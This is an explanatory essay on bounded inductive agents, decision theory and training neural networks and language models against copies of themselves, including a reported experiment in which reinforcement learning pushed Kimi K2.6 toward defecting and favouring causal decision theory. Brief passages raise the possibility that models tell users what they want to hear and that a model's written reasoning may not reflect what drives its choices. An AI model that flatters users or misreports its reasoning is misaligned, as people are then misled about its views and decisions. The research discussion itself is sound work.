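| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

From round 7 on, the overpromising hypothesis wins only when its allowance has raised its wealth above 2/3, and each win reduces its wealth by more than 1/3. Its wins become rarer as the allowance shrinks. It wins 20 of the first thousand rounds, the last three being rounds 412, 575 and 803, and the agent averages 0.66 over the thousand.

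The allowance has to satisfy two competing conditions. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount over time. Otherwise a good hypothesis that was unlucky in its first few tests could run out of money permanently, and the agent would never find out that it was good. But the total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must go to zero, because this money pays for bids that are too high. If the hypotheses received a total of 0.1 every round, the agent could overestimate by 0.1 forever.

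The allowance 1/(*n* *i*²) meets both conditions. Over successive rounds, hypothesis *i* receives 1/*i*² times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. In round *n*, all the hypotheses together receive (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/*n*, or about 1.64/*n*. This combined allowance averages 0.012 per round over the first thousand rounds and about 0.00002 over the first million.

A BRIA has to follow a hypothesis's advice to test it, whereas a forecaster can ignore a prediction and still check later whether it came true. As Oesterheld points out to Filan, if you ignore advice to exercise more, you never learn whether it was good. So a BRIA must occasionally follow hypotheses that have done terribly, and it never settles permanently on one choice, though the frequency of its choices converges.

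Convergence can also be extremely slow. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis would need about 10⁴³ rounds to save up 1 if it never won an auction. It may not need to save that much, since it can win with a lower bid and then grow richer by earning more than it paid. A designer can choose a larger allowance, but this also funds bad hypotheses. The results about BRIAs concern behavior in the limit and guarantee nothing about the first million rounds.

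### Why the auction meets the criterion

The proof that the agent does not overestimate is a piece of bookkeeping. Money enters the accounts as allowances and rewards, and it leaves as winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. So after any number of rounds,

total wealth = total allowance + total reward − total of the estimates.

No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so wealth is never negative. The estimates can therefore exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance, which goes to zero when divided by the number of rounds.

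To prove coverage, suppose the agent rejects some hypothesis infinitely often, and let the test set for that hypothesis be the rounds in which the hypothesis wins the auction.

The hypothesis must win infinitely often. If it stopped winning, its wealth would grow by the allowance alone and eventually pass 1, after which it could always bid its full promise. But when the agent rejects a hypothesis, its promise is higher than the winning bid, so the hypothesis would have won, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped winning.

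Its record must also sink without limit. Whenever the agent rejects the hypothesis, its wealth must be lower than its promise, and so lower than 1. Its wealth consists of its allowance so far plus the rewards it has received minus the bids it has paid. Since the allowance grows without limit while the wealth in these rounds stays below 1, the rewards must fall further and further behind the bids. The promises were at least as high as the bids, so the record, which compares rewards with promises, falls at least as far. (The published proof treats winning bids and promises as equal, but the result holds either way.)

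### Digits of π and the Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues show how a BRIA bets on remote digits of π, which a logically omniscient agent would calculate first. In round *t*, the agent chooses between a sure payment *xₜ* and an option that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. By round 50, that digit is more than a quadrillion places along. As far as they know, nobody has established whether the *n*-th digit can be guessed better than at random in less than about *n* steps. They assume that the agent can't do this.

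A sensible agent would bet on the digit when *xₜ* is below 1/2 and take the sure payment when it is above. The criterion leads to this behavior in three steps.

1. The ban on overestimating doesn't restrict the agent's choices at all. An agent could bet on π every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, or always take *xₜ* and estimate whatever the sure payment was in the previous round.
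2. Let the agent also cover the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises *xₜ*. This promise is always kept exactly, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *xₜ* in every round. But the agent might still take the sure payment every time, even when it is tiny.
3. Finally, let the agent cover hypotheses that recommend betting on π and promise 1/2 − ε, for arbitrarily small ε. Tests of such a hypothesis bring 1/2 on average, so its record grows by about ε per test. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must approach at least 1/2.

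In the limit, the agent estimates at least the larger of 1/2 and *xₜ*, and it must earn that much on average, which it can do only by choosing as the sensible agent would in nearly every round. For example, if *xₜ* alternated between 0.4 and 0.6, the BRIA would average 0.55, while always taking the sure payment or always betting on π would average 0.5.

The margin ε is needed because the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 1/2 would rise and fall by chance, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. An agent could then reject the hypothesis each time its record hit a new low and still satisfy the definition of coverage.

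The Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which *a*₀ pays a sure 1/2 and *a*₁ pays 1 only if the agent chooses *a*₀, is easier. The hypothesis that recommends *a*₀ and promises 1/2 always has a record of 0, so the agent must come to expect at least 1/2 and earn it. The agent gets nothing whenever it takes *a*₁, so it must take *a*₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The record of a hypothesis that recommends *a*₁ and promises 1 falls by 1 in every test, which justifies rejecting it. The agent never needs to know what *a*₁ would have paid in the rounds where it took *a*₀.

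### How much computation a BRIA needs

According to Theorem 1 in the paper, a BRIA is computable if a program can list the hypotheses and each hypothesis is computable. If each hypothesis takes time of order *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the BRIA takes time of order *g*(*t*) multiplied by a factor that grows without limit. This factor can grow as slowly as one likes, provided it can be computed in the time available. For hypotheses that take time of order *t*², it could be something like log log *t*.

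There may be infinitely many hypotheses, and no program can consult them all in one round. The agent therefore admits them gradually. It can ignore any hypothesis that has not yet received an allowance, because that hypothesis has no money. If hypothesis *i* gets nothing until after round *i*, at most 99 hypotheses can have received money by the end of round 100. A slower schedule makes this number smaller.

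Filan was struck by how fast this is compared with the published algorithm for logical inductors. Oesterheld explains that the auction adds very little computation beyond running the hypotheses, since the agent only has to find the highest bid and update the accounts. A logical inductor, by contrast, has to search for prices that balance its whole market.

Theorem 2 shows that some extra computation is unavoidable. Suppose a BRIA covers every hypothesis computable in time of order *g*(*t*), and in infinitely many rounds it has at least two options and an estimate below 1. Then the BRIA is not computable in time of order *g*(*t*). If it were, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option, and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, so it wouldn't be a BRIA. By the same argument, an agent that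 covered every computable hypothesis would not be computable.

So a BRIA can be rational only relative to a slightly weaker class of strategies than the class it has the resources to run. Together with Theorem 1, this means that the auction design uses close to the minimum possible computation.

### What a BRIA earns

Theorem 3 generalizes the argument about sure payments. Suppose in each round one option pays at least *Lₜ* whenever the agent chooses it, and an efficient program can pick out this option and calculate *Lₜ*. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of *Lₜ*. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises *Lₜ*. This hypothesis's record can never be negative, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

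As a result, nobody can keep draining money from a BRIA through a series of bad deals if it can always identify an option that guarantees it more. A BRIA also learns to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem if it faces the problem repeatedly and the predictor is infallible, because taking that box alone always brings a million dollars, while taking both brings a thousand.

The phrase "whenever the agent chooses it" limits the theorem to rewards that follow the agent's actual choices, so the theorem doesn't answer the causal decision theorist's complaint that one-boxers pass up a thousand. This is why Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally side with evidential decision theory in such problems. But a BRIA uses only the hypotheses' promises and a record of how well they kept them, without calculating the conditional probabilities that an EDT agent needs.

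Theorem 4 extends the result to payoffs that merely look random, like the digits of π. Suppose that one option's payoffs have means *μₜ* that an efficient program can calculate. Suppose also that no rule within the agent's computing power can select, in advance, an infinite set of rounds in which the payoffs differ from these means on average. Then the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of *μₜ*. (The published definition of this kind of randomness leaves out the averaging, but the proof relies on it.)

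The payoffs have to look random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test. An agent that could predict digits of π might test the hypothesis "bet on π" only in rounds when the digit was 0. The hypothesis would then do badly in its tests, and the agent could reject it forever even though it is good. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can't bias its choice of test rounds in this way.

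A BRIA also learns to earn at least as much as the best truly random lottery would yield on average, provided that efficient programs can calculate the lotteries' expected payoffs. It thus ends up acting as an expected-payoff maximizer would, although the BRIA criterion isn't defined in terms of expected payoffs.

### Why hypotheses must make promises

Trying out different policies and following those that have brought high rewards may seem simpler than using promises, but it fails when the problems keep changing. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Psychologists call a similar principle in animal learning the *law of effect*: responses that lead to satisfaction become more likely to recur.

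Suppose the options are amounts of money, and the rounds alternate between a choice of 0.2 or 0.4 and a choice of 0.6 or 0.9. One policy always takes the larger amount. The other takes the smallest amount above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest available. The first policy is clearly better because it would average 0.65 per round, while the second would average 0.5.

But suppose the agent tests the first policy only when the choice is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only when it is between 0.6 and 0.9. The first then averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. An agent that compared these averages would prefer the worse policy, and further testing on the same schedule would reinforce the mistake.

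Promises remove this bias because they adjust for how good the options are. The hypothesis that recommends taking the larger amount can promise 0.4 in one kind of round and 0.9 in the other. It keeps both promises, so its record is 0 wherever the agent tests it. An agent that expects only 0.6 when 0.9 is available rejects this hypothesis without justification.

The agent could do without promises if it could test both policies on the same kinds of problem, but it doesn't know which features of a problem matter. Here, testing one policy in odd rounds and the other in even rounds would test each on only one of the two kinds of choice, because the kinds also alternate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that for any deterministic testing schedule, some sequence of problems makes the tests misleading.

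Testing at random would solve this, for the same reason that medical researchers assign treatments at random. But it requires random numbers that are independent of the problems and rewards. An agent usually has these in practice, but the three researchers don't want a theory of rationality to depend on them. An agent facing an exact copy, for example, lacks them, because the copy shares whatever random numbers the agent uses.

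### Auctions for longer plans

The idea of letting rules bid for control is older than BRIA theory. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace it to John Holland's learning classifier systems and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", which were designed for tasks that take several steps. *RL* means reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In the version that *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes, the highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's payment. A rule can therefore profit by creating a situation in which others will pay to act. A BRIA's auction has no payments between winners, because every round is a separate decision with its own reward.

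Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, ran an auction like Baum's among agents based on language models. The system sets a new agent's bid just above the highest competing bid, so the agent wins the first auction it is eligible for and is tested at least once. The system deletes agents whose wealth falls below zero. A BRIA's allowance instead guarantees infinitely many tests to a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects, so the hypothesis can recover from bad luck. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents that could each write only short outputs improved from 15.9 percent correct to an average of 43.9 percent, and to 57.0 percent in the best run. A single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9 percent. These results suggest that auctions can be useful in practice, but they don't test BRIA theory, whose guarantees don't apply to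 this system.

Extending a BRIA to longer plans is difficult. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that hypotheses could promise the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. But a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan might lose the auction at step 50 to one that promises far too much and ruins the plan. The first hypothesis would have to lower its promises to allow for this.

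*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers letting a hypothesis buy a whole sequence of actions. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss that pays 15 for heads and 5 for tails, an average of 10. If owners must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, a "hyena" can wait for the toss and offer just over 10 only if it comes up heads. The original buyer then gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it will no longer bid 10, and an action worth only 8 could win the auction. If owners don't have to sell, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy control for long periods and keep better hypotheses out. Neither problem arises when every plan is a single move.

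## Training neural networks against copies of themselves

A neural network learns through small adjustments to its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. When a network plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, both players have the same weights, so every adjustment changes how both play. Whether training leads to cooperation depends largely on whether the method accounts for both changes.

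### Credit for one move or for both

Suppose both copies cooperate with probability *p*, and each draws its own random numbers. Each player's expected payoff is then 1/3 + *p*/3, because its own cooperation lowers the payoff by *p*/3 and the copy's raises it by 2*p*/3. If training raises *p* by 0.03, each player loses 0.01 through its own move and gains 0.02 through the copy's, for a net gain of 0.01.

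Standard reinforcement learning accounts only for the loss from cooperating, because it treats the copy's move as part of the environment. In *policy-gradient* methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, the network produces an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat that answer if the reward was high. When the network and its copy each cooperate with probability *p* = 0.9, cooperating earns 0.6 on average and defecting earns 0.93, so training makes defection more likely. The copy then defects more often too, which lowers both averages, but defecting still earns 1/3 more than cooperating. Training continues in this direction until the network almost always defects and earns about 1/3.

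A method that counted both effects would push just as hard in the opposite direction, toward cooperation, because −1/3 + 2/3 = +1/3. The simplest such method rewards each answer with the two players' combined payoff, so cooperative answers always get a reward 1/3 higher. This is Schwarz's idea of agents that care about each other, applied to training.

The argument that ordinary training teaches defection assumes that the copies draw separate random numbers. In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Alex Mallen argued that models that seek reward will probably behave as CDT recommends. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog took the underlying argument to be that once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines the action, so the action is correlated only with things it causes. The commenter added that training won't make the copies behave as CDT recommends if their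 randomness is also fixed so that they always choose the same action. Cooperation would then always earn 2/3 and defection 1/3, so even a training method that credits only the player's own move would teach cooperation.

Reinforcement learning can teach a network to cooperate with a strictly exact copy of itself. But two runs of a language model normally choose their words with separate random numbers, and training teaches copies of that kind to defect.

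### Learners that estimate the value of each move

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved a general result about a different family of methods, *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They study environments where the reward depends on the learner's action and also directly on its *policy*, which is its probability of choosing each action. A copy creates such an environment because it cooperates with the same probability as the learner.

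Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy if its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on and, in the long run, it nearly always takes the action it values most. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that policy. Against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to always defect, since defecting earns 1/3 more whatever *p* is. More generally, when a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

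Bell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the learner's policy but not its action. Taking one box yields 10 or 0, and taking both yields 15 or 5. In each case, the probability of getting the higher amount equals the probability that the learner takes one box. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used here, multiplied by 15, and the predictor acts as a copy with its own random numbers. The best policy is to always take one box, but a learner whose estimates are accurate for both actions can't settle on it.

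The learner has to keep exploring forever to have accurate estimates for moves it rarely makes. For a learner that eventually stops, Bell and colleagues show only that all the actions it still takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always cooperating. For example, a learner might try defecting early on, when its copy is mostly defecting too, and estimate its value at slightly more than 1/3. If it later settles on cooperating, earns 2/3, and stops exploring, it will never discover that defecting would now earn 1.

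The theorem also depends on the learner being able to randomize in a way the environment can't predict. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy. The reward then depends only on the action, so this is an ordinary learning problem. An exact copy that shares the learner's random numbers is an extreme case of such a predictor. A value-based learner would get a reward of 2/3 for cooperating and 1/3 for defecting, so it would learn to cooperate.

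Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, goes where he expects to find the traveller. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. But a learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks better can't settle on an even mixture. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem because defecting is better under every policy.

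A learner can also settle on a poor policy when a better ratifiable one exists. Suppose two copies get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because if only one player switched to *a*, it would get nothing. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent can be extremely good at responding to its environment and still end up in a bad equilibrium. Making a learner more capable therefore does not necessarily make it cooperate with its copy.

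Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work, but the calculation with *p* shows that these methods push in the same direction.

### Kimi K2.6 plays against itself

The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used a policy-gradient method to train Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts. Each prompt describes a single game between the model and another instance with the same weights and prompt. In some, the two instances run rival market stalls or fish the same lake. Others ask for a haiku or a whole number, and the payoffs depend on whether the haiku mentions a river or the number is prime. The prompts avoid words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "defect", but Kimi still reliably recognized the prisoner's dilemma.

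In sixteen of the 32 prompts, the players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. These are this report's payoffs multiplied by 3 and then reduced by 1. The other sixteen prompts are the same except that a lone defector gets 10.

The larger prize changes what is best for the two copies. If each cooperates with probability *p*, each can expect 9*p* − 8*p*². This is highest at *p* = 9/16, where it is about 2.53, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. The best shared policy in these sixteen prompts is therefore to defect nearly half the time, but the training method pushes the model past that point, towards always defecting.

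In each training step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then trained Kimi to be more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to give those that scored below it.

- A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1))/15 = −1/15.
- A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 = 16/15.
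- The average over all 16 answers is 1/2, so each cooperator is 17/30 below it and each defector is 17/30 above it.

The next step therefore makes defection more likely. The table shows the grades for other groups.

| Cooperators among the 16 | Grade of a cooperator | Grade of a defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
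| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whenever a group contains both kinds of answer, defectors score 17/15 more than cooperators. The average score equals the share of cooperators, so training lowers the average by making defection more likely. A unanimous group produces no change, because every score equals the average. The pressure to defect is stronger in the prompts where a lone defector gets 10. With eight cooperators, a defector in those prompts scores 5.4 more than a cooperator, instead of 1.13.

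The researchers ran 70 steps (35,840 answers) and stopped when training had converged. Kimi moved towards defecting, and its average reward fell. One reader of the note thought the falling reward meant the training algorithm was badly broken. The researchers replied that such algorithms improve a model's play against fixed opponents, and that the trained Kimi would earn more than the original against the same opponent.

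Another reader objected that models will naturally defect against their peers if they are rewarded for outscoring them. But defectors also have higher raw scores, so training would favour defection even without the comparison to the group. The researchers explained that subtracting the group's average score reduces random variation in the updates without changing their average direction.

The note includes three sample answers to the prompt about market stalls, where each vendor chooses whether to hold the standard price (the cooperative move) or slash it. Kimi's answer from the first step begins with the dominance argument for slashing, then considers that the other vendor is the same model reading the same text. It switches between the two options several times, mentions Hofstadter's superrationality, and ends by holding the price, with the explanation "I choose for both of us". The answer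 from step 35 also holds, again on the grounds that the two vendors will match.

In the answer from step 70, to the same prompt, Kimi still notices that the vendors are identical, but it now uses that fact only to predict the other vendor's move, rather than to choose its own. It reasons that slashing is dominant, that the other vendor will recognize this too, and that both will slash. It says that its choice can't influence the other's and slashes its price.

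These are individual answers, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determines its choice. The first answer also treats the two instances as deterministic, although their random numbers were separate. An EDT agent that understood this would need to consider how much its own move reveals about *p*. The researchers derive a general rule for this, which in terms of *a* and *b* (the probabilities that the copy cooperates if the agent does and if it doesn't) is

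*a* − *b* = (variance of *p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)),

where *m* is the agent's average estimate of *p*, and the variance measures how uncertain the agent is about it. With the payoffs used here, the agent cooperates if this is above 1/2. As before, it defects if it knows its own *p* exactly (the result is 0) or considers every *p* equally likely (the result is 1/3). But if it is sure that *p* is either 0 or 1 and doesn't know which, the result is 1, and it cooperates.

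A language model that defects in this game may therefore be following EDT, depending on how consistent it thinks its own choices are. Some readers thought FDT would also recommend defecting here. One reader argued that the grading had turned the game described in the prompts into a zero-sum game, and suggested repeating the experiment with the grading explained to the model. That would help show how far the training changes a model's reasoning when the model knows what it is graded on.

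### From defecting to endorsing causal decision theory

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether training a model to defect also changes its answers about decision theory. It might not, since a model could learn to cut prices and still answer that copies should cooperate. When asked for its favourite decision theory in 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to choose CDT. When Kimi chose something else, it mostly chose theories such as FDT or updateless decision theory rather than EDT.

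The researchers also used DTBench, a set of decision theory questions that Oesterheld and others introduced in 2024. One part tests whether a model can work out what the theories imply. Another tests the model's attitudes with 130 questions on which an answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers had moved from "EDT only" to "CDT only", two had moved the other way, and one had moved from "neither" to "CDT only". The net shift from EDT to CDT was about 32 percent of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT.

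Only three of the 24 answers concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Seven involved a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, and eight involved several parties. Three were about a stag hunt, in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too, and three were abstract. So the change extended well beyond the kind of game Kimi had trained on. It doesn't seem to come from a general loss of ability, since the trained model still got just under 90 percent of the ability questions right, and any decline was very small and hard to distinguish from chance.

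Kimi's stated views also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. When they asked, "Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma?", Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 after. But it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples, both before and after training, when they asked whether LessWrong, where many users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this game. In its written reasoning, Kimi seemed to persuade itself that cooperation was rational. This suggests that training made Kimi more likely to use one line of argument without giving it a stable opinion.

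The shift was smaller when Kimi was told how popular one-boxing was on LessWrong and then asked to choose between EDT and CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8 percent of samples before training and 25.4 percent after. The trained model still usually chose EDT.

Newer models state strong preferences too. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is best, each chose FDT in all 100 samples. One reader doubted that such answers reveal what a model prefers, because people who ask about a subject as obscure as FDT tend to like it, and a model may be saying what it expects the user to want to hear. The researchers didn't have these two models play the games, so the answers don't show how the models would play.

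According to the note, stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT. Readers pointed out that this is puzzling if reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT. One of DTBench's developers took it as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much of the relevant training with several interacting models. The developers had built the question set partly because of the result by Bell and colleagues, so that people could notice if such training began to shift models' views. But the trend could also be because stronger models have picked up more of the literature that favours FDT, or because AI companies have trained them in ways that favour cooperation. The questions about attitudes can't distinguish between these explanations.

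Another limitation of DTBench is that its attitude scores distinguish EDT from CDT but not EDT from FDT. Replying to readers, a developer said that EDT and CDT are better defined and more established, and that the team would like to add updatelessness, though this isn't a priority. Another reader called for a benchmark of what models do in actual decisions. This would be useful because the Kimi experiment links training on behaviour to a change in stated views, but doesn't show how well stated views predict behaviour in other games.

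The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed a very simple setup so that they could observe it with few resources, and they consider it very unlikely that companies will train models on games that so directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more realistic settings, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and less consistent, though companies may also do far more training of this kind. The researchers add that other training might easily override the effect, and that they have no good estimate of its size in practice. An earlier run gave broadly similar results, but they changed its prompts as it progressed. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of training, so other models may not shift as far.

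### Training networks to cooperate with their copies

One remedy is to evaluate whole policies instead of single moves. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that do this converge on the policy with the best expected result among those they consider. Against a copy, such a learner would compare an expected result of 2/3 for always cooperating with 1/3 for always defecting. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For Newcomb-like problems, it implements an agent that plans for the worst case among a range of probabilities.

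Readers of the Kimi note suggested *evolution strategies*, which train a network by making random changes to its weights and favouring the changes that score well. Both copies must receive the same change. Suppose a network cooperates with probability 0.5, and one change raises this to 0.6 while another lowers it to 0.4. Each copy earns 0.53 if both receive the first change and 0.47 if both receive the second. Training then favours cooperation even though the copies draw separate random numbers for their moves.

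The source of the reward can also matter. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected value of the agent's action. The agent uses one decision theory to seek a high score, and the overseer may use another to calculate it. For example, an EDT overseer that hadn't seen the copy's move might treat the agent's cooperation as a sign that the copy had cooperated too. It would then give cooperation the higher score, and a CDT agent would cooperate to get that score.

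The researchers who trained Kimi say that AI companies probably already reward instances trained to work together for their joint results. They also suggest teaching a model to follow the policy it would selfishly want every instance in its position to follow. They argue that such a model would always cooperate in their games, so training would have no defections to reinforce. This is right for the sixteen prompts in which a lone defector gets 2. In the sixteen in which a lone defector gets 10, however, the best shared policy is to cooperate with probability 9/16, so the model would often defect and training would reinforce those defections.

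The researchers recognize this difficulty for a payoff of 4, where the best shared probability is 3/4. They warn that a model that can't randomize reliably would drift towards always defecting, and they suggest giving it an outside source of random numbers. They also suggest instructing the model to follow CDT during training, so that it associates defecting with the instruction and doesn't learn to defect in other situations. They note that this could backfire by producing more defections for training to reinforce.

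*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and others, 2022) studies an older approach, which gives players information about how similar they are. Two people each submit a policy to play for them. Before moving, each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with some random error. A simple policy cooperates if this number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

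Suppose the measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus an error that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each player gets its own error. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and earn 2/3. Now suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9:

1. The gap becomes 0.1, so the player with the lower threshold cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8. It cooperates with probability 0.8, which saves it 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067.
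2. The other player still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates if its error is at most 0.9. It cooperates with probability 0.9, which costs the first player 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.067.

A player that lowers its threshold loses as much as it saves. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, though only just. If cooperating gave the other player more than twice what the cooperator gave up, lowering the threshold would reduce a player's payoff. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by cooperating with a policy that always defects.

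The paper proves more generally that a suitable measure of difference can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold it to, which is 1/3 in this game. Some of these outcomes favor one player, but under further conditions, such as a symmetric measure that is lowest for copies, the best equilibrium of a symmetric game like the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

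If every error doubles, the players can double their thresholds and play as before, so larger errors don't by themselves prevent cooperation. But the distribution of the errors matters. If they follow a bell curve, the equilibrium thresholds in the game used here lie at or below its peak, so each player cooperates at most half the time. If the errors have no upper limit, no equilibrium has both players cooperating for certain. Cooperation is also harder to sustain if players can sometimes fake a difference of zero, because a player can then defect more often without looking less similar.

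The researchers then tested whether neural networks could find such equilibria. They used a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are both complicated mathematical functions that a network has to learn to approximate. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1, and mutual defection −5. They trained two networks in turns, adjusting each to do better against the other's current policy.

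Without preparation, the networks generally learned to defect. In all 26 runs, at least one player scored below −5, and the average was −5.26. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, and two randomly initialized networks are very unlikely to start that way.

The researchers therefore added *pretraining*, in which each network first learned to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, the pretrained networks cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defecting as it grew. The researchers then trained the two networks in each run against each other, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

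Credit assignment helps to explain both results. During pretraining, adjusting a network also adjusted the copy it was playing, so the training update included the benefit of the copy's cooperation. When the networks later took turns training, each update changed only one player. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but soon unlearned some of that cooperation. The rest could persist because a network that defected more would look less similar to its opponent, which would then cooperate less.

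The researchers also tried LOLA, a method in which each learner takes into account how its opponent is learning. It sometimes led to cooperation, but less reliably than pretraining. However, a network pretrained to tell copies from random networks may still cooperate with a well-trained opponent that is too different to be trusted. In many other games, learning to beat random opponents is poor preparation for playing rational ones.

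As a next step, the paper proposed studying agents that learn of their similarity in more realistic ways, for example by finding out that similar training produced them. The prompts in the Kimi experiment gave the model such information by telling it that the other player had the same weights. But this statement remained true however often Kimi defected. In the earlier experiments, a network that defected more risked appearing less similar to its opponent and losing the opponent's cooperation. Kimi's defecting answers carried no such risk, because the other answers in the same group could not change in response.

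## Judging whether the theory captures the reasoning

Near the end of his 2023 interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines a game-playing neural network facing an exact copy of itself. The network might reason, "if I cooperate, then the opponent will cooperate". He thinks one should cooperate with a copy, and he finds it unfortunate that so little theory explains how a learner could come to do so. BRIA theory was partly an attempt to describe a kind of rationality that allows such cooperation. If a BRIA plays its exact copy in every round, cooperating always earns 2/3, so a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 2/3 always keeps its promise. It follows from Theorem 3 that the agent must average at least 2/3 in the limit, which it can do only by cooperating in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

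A theory can predict cooperation without explaining the network's thought. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates with its copy only because a line in its code tells it to. Four tests help to separate the thought from the move:

1. The agent has something equivalent to "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and uses it to choose.
2. It has this belief for the right reason, which is that the opponent runs the same program.
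3. It can apply the belief the first time it meets a copy.
4. It doesn't apply the belief to opponents that are not copies.

The first test also requires a second belief, "if I defect, my opponent will defect". Against a program that always cooperates, the first belief is true but gives no reason to cooperate, since defecting earns 1.

### What a promise expresses

When a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a payoff *h*, it implies a probability that the opponent will cooperate. A cooperator gets 2/3 if the opponent cooperates and 0 otherwise, so promising *h* for cooperating implies a probability of 3*h*/2. A defector gets 1 if the opponent cooperates and 1/3 otherwise, so promising *h* for defecting implies a probability of (3*h* − 1)/2. Promising 2/3 for cooperating therefore implies that the opponent is certain to cooperate, and promising 1/3 for defecting implies that the opponent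 is certain to defect.

This translation works because the agent can tell from its own move and payoff what the opponent did. In a game where two of the opponent's moves gave the agent the same payoff, the agent could not tell from a promise which one to expect.

Promises are close to the conditional expectations that an EDT agent uses. A bounded inductive agent checks "cooperate and get 2/3" only in rounds where it cooperates, and it never calculates what defecting would have earned against its copy's actual move. Learners that minimize *regret* do consider this, because they aim to do about as well as the best of a set of fixed recommendations would have done in hindsight.

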